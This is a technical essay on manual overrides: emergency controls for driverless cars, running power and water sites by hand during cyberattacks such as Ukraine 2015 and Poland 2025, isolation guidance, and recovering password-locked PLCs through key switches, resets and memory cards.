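The car should also have a limited override that works without approval. For example, if a crew member presses a button for 30 seconds and staff don't answer, the car could allow manual driving at up to 10 km/h for 200 metres, with hazard lights flashing and cameras recording. That distance takes 72 seconds at 10 km/h and is enough to clear most junctions. A thief who used the override could move the car only 200 metres, slowly and conspicuously. The speed limit must not depend on the driving computer, which may be the part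 that has failed.

### Cars without a steering wheel or pedals

An officer can drive a driverless Jaguar away because it has ordinary controls. Some driverless cars have none, and California's DMV allows them on the road if they meet federal safety standards or have a federal exemption. The same rules require the company to certify that an operator can take control in several ways, such as by using the brake or steering wheel. It is unclear how a car with neither can meet this requirement.

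Federal policy is making such cars easier to sell. In July 2026, NHTSA (2026) asked for comments on interim guidance for exemptions that would let companies deploy automated vehicles commercially. A federal proposal to stop requiring brake pedals in driverless cars would remove one reason companies need an exemption.

There are good reasons to drop the pedal. It adds cost, nobody uses it in normal service, and a passenger could press it at a bad moment. But any firefighter already knows how to use it, and removing it would leave crews more dependent on the company. Regulators could drop the pedal and still protect crews by requiring that one person at the car be able to stop it, hold it still and clear the lane without the company's help.

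Remote help is the usual substitute for manual control, and it takes two forms. California's rules define a remote assistant as someone who gives the car advice or a new goal, which the car then carries out itself. A remote driver steers and brakes in real time. If the driving software has failed, the car cannot act on an assistant's advice, so a car with no manual controls and only remote assistants would have to wait for a tow truck.

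Crews can use two other substitutes at the car itself. One is a hand controller that plugs into a socket behind a locked flap. It has a small joystick and a release that the person has to keep holding, as on OpenPodcar2. The other is a mechanical brake release with a towing point, which lets people push or pull the car.

| Means of moving the car | Driving software has failed | No phone or data link | Battery is dead |
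|---|---|---|---|
| Remote assistant | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Remote driver | Works if the commands bypass that software | Fails | Fails |
| Plug-in hand controller | Works if its wiring bypasses that software | Works | Fails |
| Mechanical brake release and towing point | Works | Works | Works |

The brake release is the crudest of these but needs the fewest other systems to be working. Pushing a 2.2-tonne car on level ground, with rolling resistance at 1.5% of its weight, takes about 320 newtons, which two people can manage. Pushing it up a 5% slope takes about 1,400 newtons, so the crew would need a winch or another vehicle. Going down the slope, the car would roll away by itself, so the brake should clamp on again as soon as the person holding the release lets go. The front wheels must also be free to steer, or the crew can push the car only in the direction the wheels already point.

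A car without a steering wheel should have a brake release and at least one powered way to move it that works without a network. Before such a car enters service, the company should test it with a fire crew who have never seen it. The test should time how long the crew take to move the car out of the lane with the phone link off and the driving computer shut down, using only the instructions printed on the car.

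## Running a station by hand during a cyberattack

A power or water company that loses the use of its control room may have to run dozens of sites at once, most of them unstaffed, whereas a fire crew has one car to move and is standing next to it. The company has to send people out to override the automation, and the time they need depends on how many of them there are, how far they must drive and what controls they find there.

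### What replaces the control room

Most substations and pumping stations run unattended. At each site, a PLC or similar industrial computer reads the sensors and operates the pumps, valves or circuit breakers. Operators monitor and control the sites from a control room through supervisory control (SCADA) software. Homeland Security News Wire's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems* explains that this arrangement appeals to utilities with small staffs because one employee can check a distant tank or receive an alarm after hours, and a vendor can diagnose a fault without travelling.

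In manual operation, people go to the site, read the gauges and work the equipment from a local panel or by hand. At a typical substation, a crew member turns a selector from "remote" to "local", which blocks commands from the control room. The crew member then opens or closes each breaker with a switch or lever. Many breakers close by releasing a spring. A motor normally winds the spring, but a person can wind it with a crank.

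The crew also needs a telephone or radio to reach a dispatcher who knows the state of the whole network. The dispatcher has to agree to each step, because closing a breaker can put voltage on a line that somebody is repairing or overload equipment further along. If the screens aren't working, the dispatcher tracks the breakers on paper.

Some automation should stay on even when a crew is running a substation by hand. Protection relays open a breaker when they detect a short circuit, much faster than a person could. They usually run on a battery at the substation, so the crew still depends on that battery.

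### The Ukrainian grid attack of December 2015

At about 3:30 p.m. on 23 December 2015, operators at a Ukrainian electricity distribution company saw the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open breakers at substations. Intruders attacked two other distribution companies within about half an hour. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), written for the US Department of Energy, the attacks cut power to about 225,000 customers.

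The operators also lost most of what they would normally use to respond:

- Screens: the intruders locked operators out of their workstations, and some of the computers would not start afterwards.
- Remote links: devices that carried commands to the substations stopped working for good, so even a repaired control room could not have closed the breakers.
- Backup power: supplies that should have kept data centres and telephone systems running switched off.
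- Telephones: customers could not get through to one company's call centre for three hours.

The number of substations is uncertain. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), from E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, gives at least 27 across the three companies but says this is probably too low. That figure must be too low, because the same analysis lists 30 at one company, Kyivoblenergo. Idaho National Laboratory puts the total at more than 50.

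The companies took their SCADA systems offline and sent engineers to operate the substations by hand. Kyivoblenergo's substations were disconnected for three hours, and power was back everywhere within six. But more than two months later, the companies still could not operate the breakers remotely and were running the substations by hand.

### Why it worked, and whether others could repeat it

The intruders opened the breakers without damaging them, so somebody only had to close them again. E-ISAC warns that a later attack could reach deeper into the control system and damage equipment. Crews with local controls could do much less about that, since a burnt-out transformer has to be replaced, which can take months.

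Taking SCADA offline was also important because any intruders who still had access could otherwise have reopened each breaker remotely as soon as the crew left for the next site.

The companies had also kept their local controls after adding remote control, and they still had enough people who could use them. E-ISAC thinks the companies' automation made them attractive targets because it allowed remote control of breakers at many substations.

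A more automated utility may no longer be able to run its stations by hand. Its local panel may be a touchscreen that gets its information from the same network as the control room, and the "local" selector may be an input that software reads. The utility may also have cut its field crews because the sites rarely need visits, and the people who remember how to switch them by hand may have retired. E-ISAC notes that the same kind of attack could work elsewhere but might have different effects. Ukraine's six-hour recovery is therefore weak evidence that another utility could do the same.

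More automation can also help if it is at the site. If a pumping station's own controller can keep the tank full when the link to the control room drops, the station needs no crew, as long as nobody has tampered with the controller. A site is vulnerable if neither its own equipment nor a person there can run it without the control room. A utility can assess how prepared it is by counting the sites that a person could operate with the network off and the staff qualified to operate them.

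### How long the crews need

Suppose ten crews set out to restore power to 30 substations. Each crew has three sites, and each site takes 40 minutes of travel and 20 minutes of switching, so the last site is restored after three hours. The number of substations and the total time match Kyivoblenergo's, but the crew numbers and travel times are only illustrative.

With half the crews, each crew has six sites, and the work takes six hours. Suppose the telephones and radios fail and each crew has to drive back to the depot for its next instructions, which adds 40 minutes after every site except the last.

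| Crews | Telephones or radios | Average site back after | Last site back after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Work | 2 h | 3 h |
| 5 | Work | 3 h 30 min | 6 h |
| 10 | Fail | 2 h 40 min | 4 h 20 min |
| 5 | Fail | 5 h 10 min | 9 h 20 min |

In the last row, the crews would reach the final five sites after nine hours. A substation's battery often lasts only about eight hours once the site has lost its own supply, so the protection relays might be dead by then, and the crews would need a portable supply before they could safely restore power.

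If crews get printed instructions for all three sites before they leave, they don't have to return to the depot for them. They then need a rule based on what they can check themselves, such as closing a breaker only if it has no warning tag and the incoming line is live. Radios that don't rely on the company's telephone exchange are better still, because conditions change during the work.

Adding crews doesn't always speed up recovery. If every site needs ten minutes of a single dispatcher's time, ten crews arriving together have to queue, and the last site is back in service after nearly six hours instead of three. A second dispatcher would save more time than five more crews.

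The order of visits also matters. If the first ten sites supply 60% of the customers, the next ten 30% and the last ten 10%, the average customer waits an hour and a half. Reversing the order raises the average to two and a half hours, for the same amount of driving.

Crews can restore power in a single round of visits, but running the sites by hand for weeks is much more demanding. Filling one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. Keeping ten two-person crews on duty at all times would take 84 people. Substations seldom need that many, because a closed breaker stays closed and the crew can leave, but pumps need more attention.

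### Water stations and stored time

A water system usually has some water in reserve, whereas a power cut begins the moment a breaker opens. In late July 2026, attacks disrupted the control equipment of more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) reports that the well pump and treatment plant stopped in Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, leaving only the water in the tower. The city asked residents to use less water. Workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow within a couple of hours, according to *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026).

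An operator can estimate how long a water tower will last once the pump stops. If 1,700 people each use 400 litres a day, the town needs about 28 cubic metres an hour, so a tower with 200 cubic metres to spare would last about seven hours, or 14 if residents halved their use. The operator should leave some of the water for firefighting and count from when the pump stopped, which may be well before anyone noticed.

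Sewage failures leave less time to respond. In Plymouth, a Minnesota city of about 80,000, 14 lift stations, which pump wastewater uphill from low points, went offline at about 12:30 a.m. on 27 July. The city also lost the pressure readings from two water towers. Its public works director, Michael Thompson, told CCX Media's *One Week Later* (2026) that staff disconnected everything from public-facing networks and switched to full manual operation. He said wastewater could have backed up into basements if they had noticed too late.

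Lift stations also need repeated visits. If each station fills in two hours and a visit takes 30 minutes including travel, one crew can cover four stations. Fourteen stations would then need four crews for as long as the outage lasts. Plymouth's outage lasted until the following afternoon, and the city reported no effect on water levels or quality.

The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reports worse outcomes elsewhere, including losses of pressure and flooding, from incidents in at least seven states. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. According to the FBI, the extent of the disruption depended partly on whether the utility could switch to manual operation, what equipment it had, and whether the affected controller ran a pump or only monitored it.

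As in Ukraine, service returned before automation. Braham's mayor told The Bond Buyer that the water system would stay off the internet and run manually for the foreseeable future. This takes more staff time, and the city did not yet know how much it would cost. After a ransomware attack in March 2026, operators in Minot, North Dakota, read gauges by hand for 16 hours, and the city needed more than two weeks to get a new server running, according to The National Law Review's *Water Treatment Facility Downed with Ransomware Attack*.

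### The CI Fortify procedure

Governments now want utilities to prepare for much longer disruptions. On 28 July 2026, the day Plymouth got its links back, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced joint guidance with Australia, the FBI and international partners on isolating vital systems. The guidance is part of the CI Fortify initiative (CI stands for critical infrastructure).

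A control system that is isolated, with no connection to any other network, can still run the plant automatically. People take over by hand where the automation has failed or where it relied on a connection that they have cut.

The guide, from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, has six steps, which come down to this:

1. Identify the vital systems, meaning the fewest that can still deliver the service. List the customers that matter most, such as other essential services, and set a target for supplying them, in megawatts or gallons per day.
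2. Map every connection to those systems, including office networks, vendors' remote access, cloud services, other utilities and rented telephone or radio links. Record who owns each one, what it carries and how long the plant can do without it.
3. Choose and build the separation points. Group equipment of similar importance and exposure, and make places where staff can physically disconnect one group from another.
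4. Write a plan that isolates the systems in stages, with the trigger for each stage agreed in advance. Keep a paper copy and test the plan on all the vital systems together, since a test of one may miss what it shares with the others.
5. Isolate, run the service alone, and keep checking that nobody has reconnected anything.

According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA wants operators to be able to work in isolation "for weeks to months". The Australian Signals Directorate had already set a target of three months in its 2025 advice.

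The third step is the most expensive. Networks that share network equipment are not physically separate, even if software keeps their traffic apart. The Australian agency calls this kind of software separation minimally effective and accepts it only as a temporary measure, because an intruder who controls the equipment can remove it. The agency also wants backup power, generators and cooling to be unreachable from less important networks, which would have helped the Ukrainian companies keep their telephones working.

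Complete isolation doesn't suit every utility. One with sites spread over hundreds of kilometres may have to use a telephone company's lines. According to the guide, it should treat those lines as hostile, encrypt everything it sends over them with dedicated equipment, and be able to rebuild its vital systems quickly.

CISA also tells operators to assume that intruders already have some access to the control network. Isolation stops intruders from sending further commands, but it doesn't undo changes they have already made. In Ukraine, intruders opened the breakers by operating the control system directly, so cutting them off in time would have kept the remaining breakers closed. If a controller holds altered instructions, staff have to bypass it and then recover it. They have to do the same when an attack disables controllers. The attacks on Polish energy sites in December 2025 raised this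 problem.

### What isolation breaks

A plant may rely on outside services that nobody thinks of as part of the control system. This table gives typical examples of effects and preparations.

| What the plant loses | Likely effect | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Login and address services shared with the office | Staff cannot log in, or devices cannot find each other | Separate services inside the control network |
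| Time signals from the internet or office | Clocks drift apart | A reference clock on site |
| Contact with a vendor's licence server | Software may refuse to start, or to run on a replacement computer | A licence that allows offline use |
| Vendor support | No remote diagnosis, and competition for engineers who can visit | Trained staff, spare parts and an agreement on priority |
| Backups and drawings on shared storage | Staff cannot rebuild a failed system | Offline copies, with the essentials on paper |
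| Data links to other utilities and the grid's dispatchers | Schedules and readings stop arriving | An agreed procedure by telephone or radio |

TechInformed reports that CISA has asked vendors to check licences for terms tied to server connections that could stop an operator from practising isolation or carrying it out in an emergency. An operator should settle these terms when buying the equipment, while it still has some bargaining power.

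A short test of running without time signals can mislead, because clocks drift apart slowly. An ordinary computer clock can drift by about 20 parts per million, or 1.7 seconds a day. Two clocks drifting in opposite directions would be only a fraction of a second apart after an hour, but more than five minutes apart after 90 days. A widely used login system rejects differences of more than five minutes by default, so it might lock staff out in the third month. Records from different substations would become hard to put in order much sooner.

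Isolation also creates risks. The systems miss security updates, outside specialists can no longer monitor them, and staff start carrying files in on memory sticks, which can bring in the malware that isolation was meant to keep out.

### When to disconnect

Shutting down the controller that runs a pump also stops the pump, so an operator who disconnects too early may cause the outage they are trying to prevent. Waiting too long, however, leaves the intruder in control.

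The risk of acting early depends on which connection the operator cuts. When the link to a substation is cut, a breaker normally stays in its last position, so power keeps flowing and the operator loses only the ability to monitor and control the substation remotely. That is tolerable for a few hours on a quiet day, but less so in a storm, when breakers trip and somebody has to reset them.

As a simple rule, disconnecting is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*, where *C* is the loss from disconnecting, *L* is the loss it prevents, and *p* is the probability that *L* would otherwise happen. Suppose a successful attack would cause a loss of 100 units. Blocking remote workers causes a loss of perhaps 1 unit, so the operator should do it if the chance of such an attack is above 1%. If complete isolation causes a loss of 30 units, the operator should do it only if the chance is above 30%.

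This is the reason for disconnecting in stages. The Australian agency gives a five-stage example for a fictional electricity transmission company, and the table adds the likely drawbacks of each stage.

| Stage | What the company cuts | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote workers' access to the control systems | Specialists have to travel to the site |
| 2 | Remote access from inside the company's own buildings | Staff have to use the control room's own terminals |
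| 3 | All links between the control systems and other networks | Billing, reporting and maintenance planning go manual |
| 4 | Less important links between control systems | Operators telephone for some readings |
| 5 | Everything outside the vital systems | The plant runs alone, with crews at the sites that need them |

The agency wants the triggers set in advance and tied to the company's plan for handling incidents. A good trigger is something an operator can see without an investigation, because waiting for proof would take too long. For example, if a breaker moves and nobody in the control room commanded it, the shift supervisor could go straight to stage 3 without asking permission. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the Ukrainian companies had little time to respond once the breakers began to open. The third company was attacked about half an hour after the first, which would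 have given it time to cut remote access if the first company had recognised the attack and phoned a warning.

Crews can set out before the operator decides whether to isolate completely. A false alarm wastes a few trips. In a real attack, crews are at the most important sites after 40 minutes and can keep them running, so complete isolation does less harm. If their presence reduces that harm from 30 units to 10, the operator can justify isolating at a 10% chance of an attack, well before the evidence is conclusive.

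## Taking back a locked controller with key switches, jumpers and resets

Crews can run a station by hand for days or weeks, but the utility eventually needs its controllers back. If an intruder has altered a PLC's program, or stopped the PLC and locked it with a password, someone usually has to go to the cabinet and use a physical control such as a key switch, jumper, reset button or memory card. Meanwhile, a hand/off/auto selector may let staff run the equipment without the controller.

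Key switches, jumpers and resets can be hardwired or read by software, and after an attack it also matters which software reads them. Software cannot override a control that breaks a circuit. A control read by the start-up code works as long as that code is intact, and a good design stores the code where nobody can rewrite it over the network. A control read only by the ordinary firmware is the weakest, because the intruder may have altered that firmware.

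| Control | If it makes or breaks a circuit | If software reads it | What it doesn't solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key switch | Blocks the signal that writes to program memory | Firmware decides whether to refuse changes | Changes made before someone turned the key |
| Jumper | Blocks the write signal in the same way | Start-up code checks it when the power comes on | Someone has to open the case |
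| Reset button | Forces the processor to restart | Starts a routine that erases programs and settings | A restart runs the same program again; a factory reset leaves none |
| Removable memory | Taking the card out removes whatever is stored on it | Start-up code has to read the new card | The copy on the card may be old or altered |
| Hand/off/auto selector | Disconnects the controller's output from the motor | Controller reads the position and acts on it | In hand, the program's interlocks no longer work |

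### Key switches

A key switch sets what the controller will accept. On Rockwell Automation's controllers, the run position blocks online editing, program downloads and firmware updates, according to the company's *Change the Operation Mode*. The program position allows changes but stops the program. The remote position lets an engineer choose the mode from a computer, which is convenient but lets an intruder do the same.

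Turning a controller's key to stop can leave some outputs on. *Value of PLC Key Switch Monitoring to Keep Critical Systems More Secure*, by the industrial security company Dragos, explains that the stop position on a Triconex safety controller sets most outputs to zero, but outputs configured as "retentive" keep their last value. A valve on such an output could stay open. On Rockwell's controllers, turning the key from program to remote leaves the program stopped. The technician has to turn the key to run first, and one who doesn't know this may think the controller is still broken.

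Rob Hulsebos of the security company Forescout asks whether malware could ignore the key. The program is properly protected if the switch is wired into the memory circuit and makes the program memory read-only. But if the switch is only an input to the processor, software enforces the restriction, and malware can change that software. Manufacturers rarely disclose which design they use, so an owner would have to trace the circuit board, analyse the firmware or both to find out.

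MITRE's *OT Mode Switch* defines the term to include both physical keys and software-only controls, so a buyer can't tell from the name which kind a controller has. The buyer should ask the manufacturer in writing whether any program on the controller can write to program memory while the key is in the run position.

### Jumpers and reset buttons

A jumper can protect memory by interrupting the line that carries the write signal. Other jumpers change the voltage on a pin that the start-up code checks, for example to make the controller accept new firmware through a local port. This second kind depends on software, but it may be more useful in a recovery because it can revive a controller whose main firmware is ruined. Jumpers are slow to use because somebody has to cut the power and open the case, and one left in the wrong position can leave the controller unprotected for years.

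"Reset" can mean a restart or a factory reset. A restart button wired to the processor's reset pin works even when the software has frozen, but the processor then reloads the same program, including any malicious changes. A factory reset erases the program, settings and passwords, but it relies on a routine inside the controller, so it works only if that routine and the memory it needs are intact.

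One control can do more than one of these jobs. On the controller in Siemens' *CPU 1515-2 PN (6ES7515-2AN03-0AB0)* (2022), the same sequence of button presses clears the memory with a memory card inserted and restores factory settings without one, so an engineer working quickly could easily do the wrong one. The manual also describes the run and stop buttons as giving or withholding "permission" to run, which suggests that software reads them.

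### Removable memory

Staff can use a memory card to replace a program they can no longer reach over the network. According to the manual for Siemens' small S7-1200 controller, cited by Mihalev (2010) on the company's support forum, an empty transfer card erases a password-protected program so that an engineer can load a new one. Another contributor, sancruz (2024), says the S7-1200 cannot be reset without a card if the password is lost.

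Each site therefore needs to have the card in stock as a spare part before an attack. The card erases the locked program without revealing it, so staff also need their own saved copy of the program.

The card reader detects the position of the write-protect tab on an ordinary SD card, and software can then either block writes or ignore the tab. The tab does not disconnect anything inside the card, so a backup is safe from alteration only when the card is out of the machine.

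### Hand/off/auto selectors

A hand/off/auto selector lets staff run a motor while the controller is out of action. In auto, the controller's output switches the motor on and off. In hand, the selector disconnects that output and connects a local start circuit. In off, neither can start the motor. DoD's *Cybersecurity of Facility-Related Control Systems (FRCS)* (2023), a US defence design standard since cancelled, lists these selectors, local gauges and manually operable valves as features for designers to consider for operation after a failure.

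The gauges are necessary because running the pump in hand mode also bypasses any interlock in the controller's program. If a tank has room for 30 cubic metres and the pump delivers 90 cubic metres an hour, the tank overflows after 20 minutes unless someone stops the pump. Essential protections, such as the motor's overload switch and a high-water float switch, should therefore be wired into the part of the circuit that hand and auto modes share.

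On some machines the selector only sends a signal to the PLC, so it has no effect when the PLC has stopped. On others it connects to a variable-speed drive, an electronic unit that sets the motor's speed. This connection bypasses the PLC but still depends on the drive's firmware and settings.

Hand operation doesn't suit every machine. Suppose a steam turbine and its generator, at normal speed, store as much energy as the turbine produces in four seconds at full output. Stored energy rises with the square of speed, so running 10% too fast takes 21% more energy. If the generator suddenly loses its electrical load at full output while the steam stays on, the turbine reaches that speed in 0.84 seconds. Nobody can close a steam valve that quickly by hand, so a turbine has to stay shut down until its automatic speed control and protection work again.

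### A key left in the program position

In 2017, malware called Triton infected safety controllers, the PLCs that shut a process down when it becomes dangerous, at a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia. The malware could install itself only while the controller's key was in the program position, according to *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), an advisory from ICS-CERT, the US government's industrial cybersecurity team. Andrew Kling of Schneider Electric, which makes the controllers, says in Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported* that somebody had left the key in that position. Dragos concludes that the attack would have failed with the key in the run position.

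CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019) found that an infected controller carried out the intruder's commands in every key position, including run. The key therefore had to be in the right position before the attack, and turning it back afterwards would not have helped. A full reset did remove the changes to the firmware, because they existed only in working memory.

People leave keys in the program or remote position to avoid travelling to the site. If a company has 30 unstaffed sites, each needing four program changes a year and a 40-minute drive each way, turning the keys in person takes 160 hours of driving a year. The extra work is noticeable but modest for protecting 30 stations.

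### The Polish heat and power plant

On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, coordinated attacks hit several parts of Poland's energy sector. Security software blocked an attempt to destroy data at a plant supplying heat to nearly half a million customers, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026 by CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber incident team. The attack on a smaller plant, which generates electricity and supplies heat to about 50,000 residents, became public only in August, when CERT Polska published its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

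Staff there found that several Siemens PLCs had stopped. A password prevented staff from restarting the controllers or changing their programs. The steam turbine shut down, and so did the system that treats water for the plant's own use.

| Approximate time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:30 | Intruder becomes active on the plant's network that day |
| 7:00 | Attack disrupts the plant's control systems |
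| 7:30 | Staff begin recovery |
| 10:10 | Intruder's activity on the plant's network ends |

The staff restored the PLCs to factory settings, which removed the password, and reloaded saved copies of the programs. The plant was out of service only briefly, and customers kept their heat and electricity. CERT Polska credits the operators' prompt response but doesn't say how long the outage lasted.

For about the first two hours and 40 minutes of the recovery, the intruder was still on the network and might have stopped the reloaded PLCs again. CERT Polska mentions no second stoppage, but the plant may have been lucky.

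Maintenance was under way, so the staff assumed that a contractor's engineers had caused the fault by mistake. They reported the stoppage only for information, but CERT Polska knew of the other incidents that day and investigated it as a possible attack. If a PLC has a password that neither the staff nor the contractor can account for within a few minutes, somebody should unplug the PLC from the network.

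The factory reset allowed a quick recovery but destroyed evidence by erasing the logs on the PLCs. Siemens confirmed that nobody could recover the logs. The investigation took more than three months.

The staff's choice was still reasonable, given the weather and the number of people who depended on the heat. A plant can avoid this choice by keeping a spare PLC of each important type. Staff can then install the spare, load the saved program and keep the original for investigators. According to Siemens' *SIMATIC S7-1500/ET 200MP Automation system* (2023), the company's larger controllers can also send log messages to a separate server, so that a copy survives a reset.

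Manufacturers could make this easier by keeping logs through a factory reset. A router at a wind farm attacked the same day kept its logs because it ran older firmware, and investigators were able to read them.

### Equipment that a factory reset could not revive

One controller at the smaller plant, made by WAGO, did not recover. Its partition table, which records how the memory is divided, was corrupt. Staff tried a factory reset, but it didn't repair the table, and the controller still could not start. A specialist laboratory recovered no data from it.

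The intruder had reset ten other devices at the plant to factory settings. Seven were serial device servers, which connect older equipment to a network, and three were network switches. The intruder had then given them new passwords and addresses that made them unreachable. Someone who can trigger a factory reset remotely can therefore use it for sabotage as well as recovery.

At about 30 wind and solar sites, the damage was harder to reverse. CERT Polska's January report describes controllers with corrupted firmware that restarted endlessly, and others that had lost their system files. At two sites, protection relays shut down and would not restart. The network operators lost contact with the sites and could not control them remotely, but the sites kept generating electricity.

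The effect on customers depended far more on what each device did than on how badly it was damaged. The PLCs at the heat and power plant were recoverable, but the turbine could not run without them. Many controllers at the wind and solar sites could not be restored with an ordinary reset, but generation did not depend on them because they handled communication and remote control.

When a controller's firmware is corrupt, someone usually has to load a new copy directly into the device or replace the device. If a company has 30 controllers, an attack can disable all of them in a morning, but companies tend to buy spares for occasional breakdowns. With a 2% chance of each controller failing in a year, the company would expect 0.6 failures a year, and one or two spares would seem generous. A protected start-up program that accepts new firmware through a local port would reduce the number of spares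 needed, because staff could repair most of the damaged units in place.

### A recovery order

The following order suits most PLCs. The manufacturer's instructions fill in the details, and staff need them on paper.

1. Make the process safe. Put pumps and valves in hand or off, and keep any turbine shut down. The later steps stop and restart the controller, and its outputs may freeze, drop to zero or switch on unexpectedly.
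2. Isolate the controller. Unplug its network cable and any cellular or maintenance link, so that nobody can stop or alter it again during the repair. If other controllers may be affected, start the plant's wider isolation plan.
3. Record the evidence. Photograph the lights, display and key position, write down the time, and copy the logs if the controller allows it. Do this before cutting the power, because some traces exist only in working memory. Keep the old memory card and use a new one.
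4. Reset the controller to factory settings. A restart alone could bring back the altered program and the unknown password. If the controller doesn't start after the reset, replace it.
5. Load a verified offline copy of the program, because a copy stored on the plant's network may contain the intruder's changes.
6. Test the outputs with the equipment in hand or off. The controller can then switch its outputs without moving anything, and staff can compare its indicator lights with what the program should do. They should also trigger each alarm and shutdown on purpose. After that, return one machine at a time to auto.
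7. Turn the key to run, take it out, and reconnect the network last. Set new passwords first, restore one link at a time and watch for unexpected commands. If a computer that the intruder reached goes back online too early, it can undo all the earlier work.

If people are in danger, staff should skip the third step, copying the evidence. Otherwise they should do it, because it adds little time. Suppose three PLCs each take 20 minutes to reset and reload, and copying the evidence takes another ten minutes per PLC. One engineer working alone finishes in 90 minutes instead of 60. If a colleague copies the evidence from each PLC while the engineer resets the previous one, they finish in 70.

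A controller that seems to run normally also needs checking. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory updated in July, describes an altered program at one US site that still did its ordinary job but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. The advisory also reports changes that disabled shutdowns and alarms, so a system could become dangerous without warning its operators.

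The FBI and its partners therefore recommend checking the program before turning the key to run, because that position locks in whatever program the controller holds. This is sound advice if the controller is already isolated. If the controller is still running and staff can't isolate it, turning the key immediately may be better, since this can block further changes and staff can turn the key back after the check. This doesn't apply to a stopped controller, because turning its key to run may start the machinery.

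Engineers need a trustworthy record to check a saved program against. When they approve a program, they can calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and write it on paper. If the saved file later gives the same hash, nobody has altered it since approval. The file may still be out of date. A two-year-old copy may lack the code for a valve that the plant added last spring, so the paper record should also list later changes.

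The date of the copy also matters, because the intruder had been exploring the smaller Polish plant's network since about 18 December, 11 days before the attack. Any copy saved on that network after then could have been altered. Nobody at the plant knew this on the morning of the attack, which is a good reason to keep several older copies offline.

### Keeping resets easy for staff and hard for everyone else

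A trespasser can wipe a locked PLC with the same control an engineer uses to recover it. Passwords don't prevent this, because a reset exists partly to get past a lost password. Data on removable cards is also at risk, and PLCnext's *Protection against physical access* warns that an external SD card on one of its safety controllers makes unencrypted information available to anyone with physical access.

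Requiring someone to be at the device is a good starting point. If a factory reset works only through a button on the controller, staff on site can use it without exposing it to remote intruders. The remaining risk comes from people who can get into the building.

Under DoD's standard, a controller should be at least as hard to reach as the equipment it runs, which is a sensible measure of how much physical protection is enough. A burglar who can reach a pump can already wreck it with a hammer, so an elaborate lock on its controller adds little. A controller that runs equipment in several buildings needs as much protection as the most important of them. Secret changes deserve more concern than open damage, because staff may not notice an altered program for months but will notice a smashed panel in the morning.

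Locked cabinets are the usual first measure. Some controllers also have their own lock, and Siemens' *CPU 1511T-1 PN (6ES7511-1TK01-0AB0)* (2016) describes a front panel that takes a small padlock or a security seal. A seal doesn't stop anyone from opening the panel, but a broken one shows that someone has. Tampering can still go unnoticed until staff next inspect the seal.

An alarm on the key's position alerts operators faster. After the Triton malware attack, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) advised plants to alert operators whenever the key was in the program position, and to remove the key and store it securely. A widely used list of PLC programming practices, reprinted by Instrumentation Tools, also recommends repeating the alarm near the end of the shift, so that staff don't leave while a contractor's work is unfinished and the controller is still open to changes.

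Most such alarms are part of the PLC's own program, and Dragos concedes that an intruder might disable them. Network monitoring can't replace them completely because, according to Forescout, it can detect someone sending a new program to the controller but not the position of the key switch. It is safer to wire a spare contact on the key switch or the cabinet door to a separate alarm panel. There should be a way to silence that alarm for a limited time during planned maintenance, since operators who hear it every day will ignore it.

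A two-person rule makes it harder for one employee to change a program secretly, but it can delay recovery on a night shift with one operator. The rule should apply only to program changes, so that the operator can still stop the machine or run it by hand.

| Action | Where to put the control | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the machine or run it in hand | Outside of the cabinet | Any trained operator, alone |
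| Turn the key out of run | Inside the locked cabinet | One authorised engineer, with an alarm in the control room |
| Reset the controller or load a program | Inside the locked cabinet, behind a seal | Two people, one of them by telephone if necessary |

The cabinet key has to be available at night as well. If the only key is at a depot 40 minutes away, every recovery starts at least 40 minutes late. A numbered, sealed box on site can hold the key, a blank memory card, an offline copy of the program and the printed recovery steps. Staff should inspect the seal on their rounds and replace the offline copy whenever engineers approve a new version of the program.

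## Testing the override and keeping people able to use it

An override can fail months before anyone needs it. The machine still runs normally when a switch has corroded or an engineer has forgotten the procedure, so only a test will reveal either problem.

### How often to test the switch

A relay contact that has welded shut is a hidden failure, because it has no noticeable effect until someone presses the button. Suppose hidden failures occur at a constant rate λ, and a test every *T* hours finds and repairs all of them. The chance that the switch fails when someone needs it then grows from close to zero just after a test to about λ*T* just before the next one, so it averages about λ*T*/2.

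Suppose an override switch has a hidden failure rate of 2×10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one failure in 57 years. Its chance of failing on demand is 0.0088 with yearly tests (every 8,760 hours) and 0.00073 with monthly tests (every 730 hours).

Suppose the machine has a second switch, so that either one can stop it, and that 10% of failures disable both at once. With yearly tests, the chance that a shared failure has disabled both switches is 0.1 × 0.0088, or about 0.00088. The chance that both have failed independently is (0.9λ*T*)²/3, or about 0.00008. Because shared failures account for most of the remaining risk, separating the switches matters more than duplicating them.

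| Arrangement | Chance of failure on demand | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| One switch, tested yearly | 0.0088 | 114 |
| One switch, tested monthly | 0.00073 | 1,370 |
| Two switches, tested yearly, 10% of failures shared | 0.00096 | 1,040 |
| Three switches, tested yearly, 10% shared | 0.00088 | 1,140 |
| Two switches, tested yearly, 5% shared | 0.00053 | 1,890 |
| Two switches, each tested yearly but six months apart, 10% shared | 0.00049 | 2,040 |

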